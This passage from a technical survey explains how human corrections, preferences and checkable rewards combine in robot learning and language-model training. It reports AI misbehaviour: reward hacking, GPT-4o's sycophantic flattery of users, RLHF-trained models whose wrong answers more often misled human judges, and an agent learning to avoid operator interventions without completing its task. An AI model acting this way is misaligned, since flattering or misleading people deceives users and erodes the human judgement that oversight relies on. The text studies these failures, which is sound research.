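Jiang and colleagues also used corrections from real people, with fewer than 500 per task. In the driving task, the proxy reward penalised only crashes. ICoPro's agent drove at an average speed of 29.0 and crashed in 22% of episodes, while an agent that only imitated the corrections averaged 27.9 and crashed in 41%. In Seaquest, the agent trained with human corrections rescued an average of 3.2 divers, compared with 2.1 for imitation alone and 1.9 for the simulated labeller, which had trained for 46 times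 as many steps. The corrections added a goal missing from the proxy reward, which in turn compensated for gaps and mistakes in the corrections.

This worked because the signals had different faults. Jiang and colleagues expect such differences to be common, but they leave open what assumptions would guarantee that combining the signals helps. When the proxy reward and a person favor different actions, the agent can infer that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. Even when they agree, they may share a mistake, especially if the same designer wrote the reward and trained the labellers.

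Designers can settle some conflicts in advance if they know what each signal measures well. A crash sensor detects a crash more reliably than a person who was looking elsewhere, but it doesn't measure whether the passengers found the ride comfortable. The designers could therefore use the sensor's reading to decide whether there was a collision, even if the person disagrees, and follow the person's feedback when it conflicts with the proxy reward about driving style.

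## Human interventions in robot learning

Training on real robots often combines a detector with a person. The detector gives a reward when the robot completes the task and usually nothing earlier. The person watches with a controller in hand, takes over when the robot goes wrong, and hands control back a few steps later. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists several recent systems of this kind. Some fine-tune vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements.

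An intervention gives the robot two signals. The person's movements suggest what the robot should have done, and her stepping in suggests that its last few actions were bad. Either signal can be wrong, because she may steer clumsily or react late.

HG-DAgger, an imitation method that most of these studies use for comparison, learns only from the operator's movements. It adds each corrective action to a dataset and trains the robot to copy it, so the robot will be clumsy if the operator is. The newer methods use reinforcement learning to improve on what the operator did. On real robots, they usually detect success with a classifier trained on human labels, which makes the classifier a reward model.

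### Corrections as experience

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, which much of the later work builds on. An operator first steers the robot for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier trained on these examples is generally more than 95% accurate. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot begins to practise.

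HIL-SERL keeps two stores of experience. The first holds the demonstrations and every step the operator steered. The second holds every step from practice, including those the operator steered. Each training batch takes half its steps from each store. If the first store held 3,000 steps and the second 30,000, training would use each step the operator steered 11 times as often as each of the robot's own.

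The learner is off-policy, like Q-learning, so it can estimate the value of a correction without copying it. Discounting also favors finishing faster than a slow correction did. With γ = 0.97 and a success reward of 1, succeeding in 50 steps is worth about 0.22 and succeeding in 25 steps about 0.47. The robot can therefore learn from a clumsy correction that success is possible and still earn more by finding a quicker route. Robots trained with HIL-SERL took an average of 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 for robots trained by imitation.

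The tasks included inserting a memory card, assembling a shelf and fitting a timing belt over pulleys. HIL-SERL succeeded in every test trial, mostly after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. In three of the tasks, Luo and colleagues also trained the robot without human corrections. With no demonstrations either, it never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations, it always flipped an object in a pan, but it inserted the memory card in only 48% of trials and never assembled a car dashboard.

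### Stepping in as a penalty

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) derives its reward from the operator's decision to step in, which HIL-SERL does not explicitly use. The step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. The agent needs no task reward, so RLIF belongs to the human-only setting.

RLIF is based on the idea that people can often recognise a mistake more easily than they can correct it. A safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision has acted sensibly, but a car that copied her would learn only to brake at the last moment. RLIF penalises the step that made her brake, and the penalty spreads back to earlier steps through the value estimates, so the car can learn to avoid the situation.

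This works only if people step in at informative moments. In most of the simulations, the simulated teacher stepped in about 95% of the time when its own action was better than the robot's by more than a set margin, and about 5% of the time otherwise. It used one trained model to judge actions and another to steer, so it could judge well even if it steered badly. The table gives the results for the teachers that steered worst, on a scale where 100 is a reference expert's score.

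| Task | Teacher's own driving | RLIF, informed timing | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen with a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walker | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopper | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

Informed timing clearly helped, but it doesn't explain why the hopper scored 75 with random timing. The agent began with expert recordings in which every step had a reward of 0, the highest possible in RLIF. That probably encouraged it to behave like the expert whatever the teacher did. The teacher's judgement was also unusually good. When the walker's teacher used a judge trained on poor driving, the walker's score fell from 103 to 34.

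Luo and colleagues also prove a bound on how far RLIF's policy falls short of the optimal return *V*\*:

$$V^* - V^{\text{RLIF}} \le \min\left\{V^* - V^{\text{judge}},\; V^* - V^{\text{driver}}\right\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

*V*ʲᵘᵈᵍᵉ is the return of the policy behind the teacher's judgement, and *V*ᵈʳⁱᵛᵉʳ is the return of her driving. δ is the margin she tolerates, and ε measures how often the learned policy differs from those two policies. The matching bound for imitation contains only the driving term, so good judgement can make up for bad driving in RLIF but not in imitation. If she is bad at both, the RLIF bound guarantees little.

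An expert user trained a real robot arm to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. After about 20 minutes of training, the arm succeeded in all 20 test trials. The success rate on a second task, unfolding a cloth, was 95%.

If there is no task reward, however, an agent can avoid interventions without getting anything done. Suppose the corridor operator steps in only when the agent pushes against the wall, because pacing looks harmless. Pacing between cells 3 and 4 then earns 0, the same as reaching the goal. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observed a similar failure when they ran RLIF on a simulated cabinet-opening task. For the first 3,000 training steps, RLIF did about as well as a version with a success reward, but then it quickly got worse. They attribute the decline to RLIF learning mainly to avoid interventions.

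### How consistently people step in

RLIF assigns its penalty to a specific step, so the operator's timing matters. To measure how consistent that timing is, Zhang and colleagues collected 100 videos of π₀, a general-purpose robot model, failing at 52 manipulation tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would have intervened.

For both operators, more than half of the interventions differed in timing by more than 10 frames (a third of a second at 30 frames per second). The second operator's timing varied more, with 39% of interventions differing by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100 frames (over 3.3 seconds).

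RLIF's real robot chose ten actions per second, and its episodes lasted at most five seconds. At that rate, a shift of 10 frames moves the penalty by about three steps, and one of 100 frames moves it across two thirds of a full-length episode. Operators holding a controller might react more consistently than people watching recordings, or less consistently after an hour of work. Like the repeated-clip experiment, the study couldn't detect a constant error, such as always stepping in two seconds late.

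### Learning a range of returns

GAINS, which Zhang and colleagues built in response, bases its reward on both task success and interventions. The robot gets +10 for completing the task and −1 for the step just before an intervention or for breaking a safety rule. Other steps get 0 in simulation and −0.05 on real robots, apart from a small penalty for opening or closing the gripper.

An inconsistent operator can make the same action lead to very different returns. Suppose a robot can push a box along the edge of a table. Half the time it succeeds at once and gets +10. The other half, the operator steps in and the attempt fails, for a return of −1, so the average return is 4.5. A safer route always succeeds but takes 26 more steps, so its return is also about 4.5 with GAINS's discount factor of 0.97. A critic, the part of the learner that estimates action values, cannot distinguish these routes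 if it stores only the average.

GAINS instead learns a distribution of returns for each action. Each of its two critics predicts 25 quantiles, which run from how badly things might turn out to how well. When GAINS computes the targets for training the critics, it discards the highest predictions, because learned values tend to be too optimistic. To choose an action, the robot samples several candidates from its policy and takes the one with the best lower tail:

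$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_i \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)} \sum_{\tau_j \le \tau_{\text{th}}} z_{\tau_j}(s_t, a_i)$$

Here *z* is a predicted quantile of the return, τⱼ is its position in the distribution, and τₜₕ is the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the risky route scores −1 on average and the safe one 4.5. The researchers used 0.5 for two simulated tasks and 0.7 for the other two, so the robot ignored only the best outcomes. A cut-off of 0.1 slowed learning in the cube-picking task because the robot became too cautious.

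The critics' usual loss limits the effect of any prediction error larger than 1, which would weaken the signal from a rare +10 reward. GAINS therefore raises that threshold to 10. In an ablation on one task, restoring the usual threshold lowered success by 30.7%, although the robot was also more cautious and broke fewer safety rules.

The distribution doesn't show why returns vary. A low return may come from a dangerous action or from a nervous operator, and GAINS doesn't separate the two. If one operator often steps in early and another rarely does, a robot that acts on the lower tail behaves as though the nervous one were always watching. This caution is reasonable near a fragile object, but it can stop the robot from trying something useful.

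In simulation, GAINS reached 94% success at arranging boxes, which Zhang and colleagues report as a 44% improvement over RLIF and 67% over HIL-SERL. It also clearly outperformed the other methods at straightening a rope. On two easier tasks, it did about as well as AWAC, a method that imitates stored actions more strongly when they seem better than usual. The researchers were generous to RLIF in one respect, because they gave it the success reward and safety penalties too.

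In these simulations, people decided only when to step in. Trained policies then did the steering, more consistently than a person would have. For the box and rope tasks, where GAINS had its two clearest wins, the researchers had trained those policies with GAINS itself, using a more detailed reward.

People supplied the corrective movements in two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug. GAINS passed 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes in both and completed the tasks faster than the human demonstrations did. RLIF did poorly with the plug, perhaps because operators couldn't see the contact well and stepped in late. The success rates are rather coarse because each covers just the last ten training episodes, averaged over only three runs.

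### Better than the action it replaced

GAINS deals with unreliable timing, but the corrective movements can be unreliable too. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the operator's action was better than the one it replaced. The system stores both actions as a preference and trains the policy to move towards the operator's action and away from the rejected one. The policy also learns from a reward of 1 for success.

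A learned gate between 0 and 1 sets the strength of this preference in each state. Where the operator has intervened, the target for the gate is

$$\beta_{\text{target}}(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left[Q(s,a_{\text{human}}) - Q(s,a_{\text{robot}})\right]}}$$

where *a*ᵣₒᵦₒₜ is the action that the current policy would choose. Elsewhere, training pushes the gate towards 0. As the robot improves, its own action catches up with the operator's and the target falls to 0.5, or lower if the robot overtakes her. But with a success reward of 1, values lie roughly between 0 and 1, so the target can only range from about 0.27 to 0.73. The gate reduces the operator's influence but never removes it in states where she has intervened.

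In a bell-pressing task, the gated robot succeeded in every trial, compared with 76% of trials when the preference had a fixed strength of 0.5. A gate with a constant target of 0.5 also succeeded in every trial, but the robot took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. Comparing the two actions' values therefore seems to have improved speed more than the success rate.

Interventions can also add information that a success reward lacks, as in the bell task. The classifier rewards any press that rings the bell, so a robot without the preference signal tended to move sideways near the bell, which could knock it over. Operators stepped in to bring the arm back above the bell, and the robot with the preference signal learned to press from there.

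The researchers tested poor corrections on a task in which the robot had to pick up a sandbag and put it in place. Operators moved the robot only to a safe area instead of back towards its goal. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52%. The success rate of SiLRI, which relies more on imitating corrections, fell from 66% to 30%.

### When a rescue rewards the mistake

In *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, Wang and Wang (2026) use a critic to decide which actions to imitate, rather than assuming that the operator's action was better. For each stored state, the critic estimates the value of the recorded action and of the action the current policy would take, and the system imitates the one with the higher estimate. A bad correction therefore does no harm as long as its estimated value is lower than that of the policy's own action.

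The critic learns from the observed return after each short sequence of actions, including any reward from the operator's later driving. Wang and Wang chose this so the robot would learn quickly from rescues. But a successful rescue also raises the estimated value of the mistake that made it necessary.

Suppose reaching the end of the corridor earns a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and the operator takes over whenever the agent steps left. The agent steps left from cell 3, and the operator moves it from cell 2 to the goal in three steps, so the mistaken step has a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73. A step right would have left the agent one step from the goal, for a return of 0.9 if it then finished. But if the untrained agent finishes only half the time, the step right averages 0.45. The critic then values the mistake above the correct step, because the mistake hands control to an operator who reaches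 the goal more reliably than the agent does.

A small penalty for needing help may not reverse this. With GAINS's rewards of +10 and −1, the recorded returns in this example would average 6.3 for the mistake and 4.5 for the correct step. RLIF avoids the problem because it has no success reward to pass back.

HIL-SERL's critic is less exposed to this problem because it estimates the value of the state after a mistake from what the robot's current policy would do there, not from what the operator did. Even so, Luo and colleagues warn in the HIL-SERL paper against repeatedly giving long interventions that end in success, because these can inflate the value estimates, especially early on, and make training unstable. They recommend making specific corrections and letting the robot explore by itself in between, though they also describe starting with long, infrequent interventions while the robot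 was still unskilled.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, criticise Max-Q Selective Imitation for crediting mistakes in this way. Their own method has four parts:

1. A separate learner studies demonstrations and rescues that ended in success, along with failures. It provides a reference action for each state and an estimate of that action's value.
2. The robot's critic incurs a penalty if it values the reference action below this estimate, but not if it values it higher.
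3. For up to ten of the robot's own steps before an intervention, training pushes the value of the robot's action below that of the reference action.
4. The robot looks for better actions within a learned neighbourhood of human actions, called the Human Action Fence. Inside the fence, it has no penalty for departing from what people did.

ReF-HIL therefore relies on the assumption that people's successful actions are a useful starting point and that better actions are similar to them. Whether this assumption holds depends on the task. When the researchers removed the fence, the success rate for routing two cables fell by 18.3 percentage points, but the rate for assembling gears rose from 95% to 100%, and the robot assembled them in about half the time.

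The third part directly addresses the mistakes before a rescue, but it also depends on how quickly the operator reacts. The robot chose ten actions per second, so the ten-step window covers one second. If the operator reacted three seconds late, the original mistake would fall outside that window, and the method could lower the value of harmless steps instead.

### The gain over imitation

Three of the studies compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger on real robots. The table gives the robots' success rates without human help. The first row averages the ten HIL-SERL tasks in which operators intervened during training, and the last row averages ReF-HIL's five tasks.

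| Tests | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL's own tasks | 54% | 100% | – |
| OHP-RL: pressing a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% |
| OHP-RL: pushing a ball | 26% | 36% | 70% |
| OHP-RL: moving a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 68% |
| ReF-HIL's tasks | 42% | 5% | 96% |

HIL-SERL did much better than imitation in its developers' tests and slightly better in two of the OHP-RL tests, but worse on all five of ReF-HIL's tasks. Training time may partly explain the difference. ReF-HIL reached 90% success within 18 to 63 minutes, whereas HIL-SERL needed 1 to 2.5 hours for most of its original tasks. Each team also adapted its competitors' software to its own robot, which may have affected the results. The tests support using reinforcement learning to improve on human corrections, but they don't give a reliable estimate of the gain.

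Wang and Wang report an even larger improvement in speed. Their method took 30 minutes to reach 99% success at inserting a real USB plug, while HIL-SERL took five hours to reach 100%. But each of the six methods they compare has the same reported success rate on the real robot as on a simulated peg task, which is very unlikely in separate experiments. They also propose tests to show which parts of their method matter, but report no results from them. These figures deserve little weight until another group repeats the experiment.

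Human judgement may contribute less to some of these results than it appears. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the operator with rules based on a single recorded demonstration, though a person still had to label each success. If the arm strayed more than two centimetres from the relevant part of the recorded path, the system guided it back, unless that meant moving backwards. If the arm got stuck, the system moved it to a safe point and replayed part of the recording. On five of six tasks, the robot reached 100% success at least as quickly as with HIL-SERL. These comparisons used fixed starting conditions, and each task involved one held object and one target, so a recorded path was a good guide.

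There is much less evidence about differences between operators. GAINS's timing study had two operators, and RLIF's real-robot trials relied on an expert user. None of the four 2026 studies that trained robots with live interventions (GAINS, OHP-RL, Max-Q Selective Imitation and ReF-HIL) compares robots trained by different operators. ReF-HIL's margins of error come from three batches of 20 test episodes, not from repeated training. In Knox and Stone's Mountain Car experiment, results depended heavily on the trainer. A success reward might reduce that dependence, but testing this would require several people to train the same robot on the same task.

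## Human preferences and checkable rewards in language models

Training a language model also depends on whether a program can check its answers or only people can judge them. The state is a prompt and the action is a whole answer, so an episode usually lasts one step. No program can judge a letter of condolence, for example, so developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, fit a reward model to those choices with the preference loss described earlier, and train the language model on the reward model's scores. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), belongs to the human-only setting.

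If the prompt asks for a sum or a sorting function, a program can compare the answer with a reference or run tests on it. The result is an environment reward, and training a model on it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers often add preference rewards for qualities the program doesn't measure, such as helpfulness and style.

### How well people judge answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge answers whose correctness the researchers could check. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They could see the passage and a language model's argument for one of the answers. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct,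 and could run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgements. Even before any reinforcement learning, the readers were wrong in 41% to 43% of cases, when guessing would have given 50%, and the students were wrong in 31%.

One student's verdicts correlated more strongly with another's (0.63) than with actual correctness (0.49). If the students' mistakes had been independent, the correlation between two students' verdicts would have been only about 0.49², or 0.24. This calculation assumes that both figures describe similar programs, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the students made many of the same mistakes. One likely reason is that they relied on a few simple tests, averaging 2.4 per program in a pilot study, and avoided large numbers and complicated text. Most students would have accepted a program that failed only on such inputs, so a majority vote would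 not have helped much.

People also make mistakes when they write the reference answers that programs check against. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 600 randomly chosen examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions in English with database queries. They found and corrected errors in 372 of them, or 62%.

These figures are for questions with right and wrong answers. Preferences about tone or style have no answer key, so researchers can measure how often annotators agree but not how often they are right.

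### DeepSeek-R1: preferences in the last 400 steps

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek combined the two kinds of reward. The company first trained a model called R1-Zero with coded rewards alone, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for these tasks because it had found such models vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model's score rises without the improvement the score is meant to measure.

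However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. So for the full model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer readable text. Adding a reward usually changes which behaviour scores highest, and here the designers accepted that change.

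R1's second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400. It says this was because more steps with the preference reward "may lead to reward hacking". DeepSeek thus reversed the order in Knox and Stone's rule that human influence should fade, and tried to limit reward hacking by using the preference rewards only briefly.

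During those 400 steps, coded rewards still applied to mathematics, coding and logic prompts, while reward models scored the general ones. A correct proof could therefore earn its reward whatever the reward model favoured elsewhere, but no checker could detect a bad score for a letter or an essay. On the general prompts, R1 was in the human-only setting, except that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied the helpfulness preferences instead of human annotators.

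DeepSeek asked V3 to judge each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and averaged the results. It kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, and made sure that preferred and rejected answers were of similar length across the 66,000 pairs. Averaging reduces random error, while randomising the order and balancing the lengths address known biases towards an answer's position and length. These steps would not have removed a mistake that V3 made all four times.

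### Thumbs up and thumbs down at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy, a tendency to please or agree with the user even when the user is wrong.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In a shorter account a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,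 OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

As in the corridor, an added reward with enough weight can change which behaviour scores highest, even if the original reward stays the same. OpenAI has not published the weights it used or said what the primary signal consists of, so it is unclear whether that signal included any checkable reward.

OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users both gave good results, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in their measures, so a bias in the ratings could have raised both the training reward and the trial result. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. It has since added tests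 for sycophancy to its release process.

### Why optimisation magnifies a shared mistake

A modest bias in people's choices can become a nearly universal habit in the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this with the standard description of RLHF, in which training raises the reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the original model. If *k* is the strength of optimisation, the best policy under this trade-off is

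$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)}$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, *r* the learned reward and π_base the original model. Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it 30% of the time and corrects it otherwise. Careful annotators would prefer the correction in 73% of comparisons, which under the Bradley–Terry rule makes its reward 1 point higher. If chance reverses a fifth of their choices, they choose the correction in 64% of comparisons, and its lead falls to 0.57 points. But if annotators share a slight preference for agreement and choose the agreeing answer in 62% of comparisons, that answer leads by 0.5 points. The table gives the share of agreeing answers after training.

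| Strength *k* | Careful annotators | A fifth of answers reversed at random | Shared liking for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 14% | 20% | 41% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 4% | 76% |
| 10 | below 0.01% | 0.1% | 98% |

Random error slows the improvement, and stronger optimisation makes up for it. With the shared bias, stronger optimisation makes the result worse.

The example assumes unlimited comparisons, as Shapira and colleagues do in their theory. When comparisons are limited, random errors also give some answers scores that are too high, and strong optimisation makes the model produce those answers more often. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the typical pattern, in which the learned reward keeps rising while people's actual preference for the answers levels off or falls. Collecting more comparisons reduces this problem but does not reduce a shared bias.

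Under weak optimisation, whether training increases or reduces agreement with false beliefs depends on the average log-odds with which annotators prefer agreeing answers to correcting ones, not on which kind they prefer more often. If annotators choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, training reduces agreement because the one strong rejection outweighs the nine slight preferences. The effect also depends on the original model, since training can't amplify agreement with false beliefs if the model never produces it.

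Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models give agreement a higher score than correction. They took questions with known answers, added a user's mistaken opinion to each, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then used a different form of optimisation, sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. As they drew more samples, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and rarer on the others. This is good evidence for the second half of the theory, the step from reward to behaviour. It doesn't show that human bias caused the scores, because the researchers didn't trace them back to the annotators.

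They also show that the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy is a penalty for agreeing with a false belief. In the example, the penalty is exactly 0.5. But to apply it, the system has to recognise which beliefs are false and which answers endorse them, so it needs a source of truth that the preferences don't contain.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since someone with a misconception will tend to favour the answer that repeats it. In ChatGPT, a thumbs-up comes from the person who wrote the prompt.

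### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether training a language model to win people's approval also makes its mistakes harder for them to detect. They trained one small model to answer questions about passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models. One predicted people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other predicted the choices of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated the students' habits with a coded reward for passing the two easiest tests.

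The judges did not know whether an answer came from before or after training. In the table, "wrong answers approved" covers only tasks that the model got wrong both times.

| Training reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | All judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
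| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. The students spent slightly longer on each program after the model was trained and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness did not explain the higher approval. But the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a student wrote. In the reading task, the trained model's invented evidence was more believable and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness as a check. Those models gave more correct answers, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

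Later work casts doubt on the size of this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so they could score how plausible an argument sounded but couldn't check it. During training, the language model received only the beginning of each passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model could therefore learn to write plausible arguments even though it had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

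Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages, a newer language model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they brought back the missing information but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study, the other reading version or the programming experiment, but they found that the programming setup also cut off about a third of the prompts.

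They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers, and point out that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' ratings. But they argue that Wen and colleagues' setup exaggerates how much it happens in ordinary RLHF with paid annotators. The original experiment is still informative about a narrower case, in which answers optimised for a poorly informed reward model also misled human judges who had the passages. This resembles the hidden installation error in Lang and colleagues' example, except that here the reward model, not the person, lacked the evidence.

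*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar combination with different measures. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, but on a benchmark of marketplace conversations, the model used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording, and true but misleading statements.

### When the answer key is wrong

A checker isn't swayed by persuasive arguments, but its reference answers can be wrong and its tests incomplete. Several studies have suggested that these flaws matter surprisingly little. According to Zhu and Kang, one group reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answers to mathematics problems came within 5% of the accuracy of a model trained on correct ones. Another group reported large gains even when 40% of the rewards were flipped at random.

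Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers from the first study and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking software had rejected a correct answer because it was written in a different form. They then used language models to help search the whole dataset and removed 16.4% of it, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

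A model trained on this cleaned set of errors, in which every reference answer was wrong, was 8.5% to 10% less accurate than one trained on correct answers, depending on the benchmark. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When 10% of the reference answers were wrong, accuracy fell by only 1.5%. When 50% were wrong, it fell by over 3%, and five algorithms designed to stabilise training or correct for noise did no better than the ordinary method. The results refute the claim that correct answers hardly matter, but they suggest that a few mistakes in a large answer key reduce accuracy only slightly.

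### A threshold for noisy checkers

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked how unreliable a checker can be before training does harm. They analysed group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question (16 for R1), subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. A checker that added the same bonus to every answer would therefore change nothing. What counts is how much more often it accepts right answers than wrong ones:

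$$J = \Pr(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) - \Pr(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})$$

*J* is the same quantity as the multiplier 1 − *e*₊ − *e*₋ from the earlier discussion of unequal error rates. A checker that accepts 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.35. If *p* is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, then on average it changes during training at the rate

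$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(*p*) the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the direction. Above zero, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear. At zero, nothing changes on average, and below zero, wrong answers take over. A *J* of 0.35 and a *J* of 1 lead to the same final accuracy, but the first takes longer. If the checker sometimes rejects right answers, the last errors also disappear more slowly, in proportion to 1/*t* instead of 1/*t*². None of this helps with a question that the model never answers correctly, because there is no right answer to reward.

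Rad and colleagues tested this by adding artificial errors to the reward while training a small model to write Python programs. Accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative, as the equation predicts. Their result also fits the claim about random reversals, since reversing 40% of verdicts leaves *J* positive, at 0.2.

A wrong answer key behaves differently, because it causes the same error every time. If the answer to a problem is 12 and the key has 15, the checker rejects every right answer and accepts every 15. For that problem *J* is at most zero, even if the average over all problems is 0.9. The corridor teacher who is wrong only about cell 4 has the same fault. In Zhu and Kang's main experiment, the wrong keys were mistakes the model had made before training, so it could easily learn to repeat them. The equation doesn't explain everything they found.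 With random numbers as the key, *J* is close to zero, yet accuracy fell well below the untrained model's.

Zhu and Kang also argue that this difference limits corrections that assume random errors at known rates. The correction Sumyk and Kosovan used makes this assumption and also requires *J* to be above zero.

### From checkers to people

The threshold applies to any judge who gives yes-or-no verdicts, including a person. The conclusion that errors only slow learning applies less well to people, because their errors depend on the question. Zhu and Kang's database experiment provides the most direct evidence about human mistakes in an answer key. They trained five models on the 600 original BIRD examples and on the corrected versions. Training on the originals lowered accuracy by 5% to 12%. Artificial errors at a rate of 50% caused a smaller loss, of over 3%, but the tasks and datasets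 differ too much for a fair comparison. The experiment also provides little evidence about preferences, because the people had written queries rather than chosen between answers.

People's error rates can also change as the model is trained. Rad and colleagues mention that a judge's *J* may drift in this way, and the reading experiment allows a rough estimate of how far. When about half of a model's answers are right, *J* is 1 minus twice the share of wrong judgements. In the Chatbot Arena version, *J* therefore fell from about 0.18 before training to about 0.04 afterwards, close to 0, where approval carries no information about correctness. The flaws in that setup probably exaggerate the fall, but a developer who measured the annotators' accuracy only at the start would still have missed it. Developers therefore have to repeat the measurement during training, on new answers whose correctness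 somebody has checked independently.
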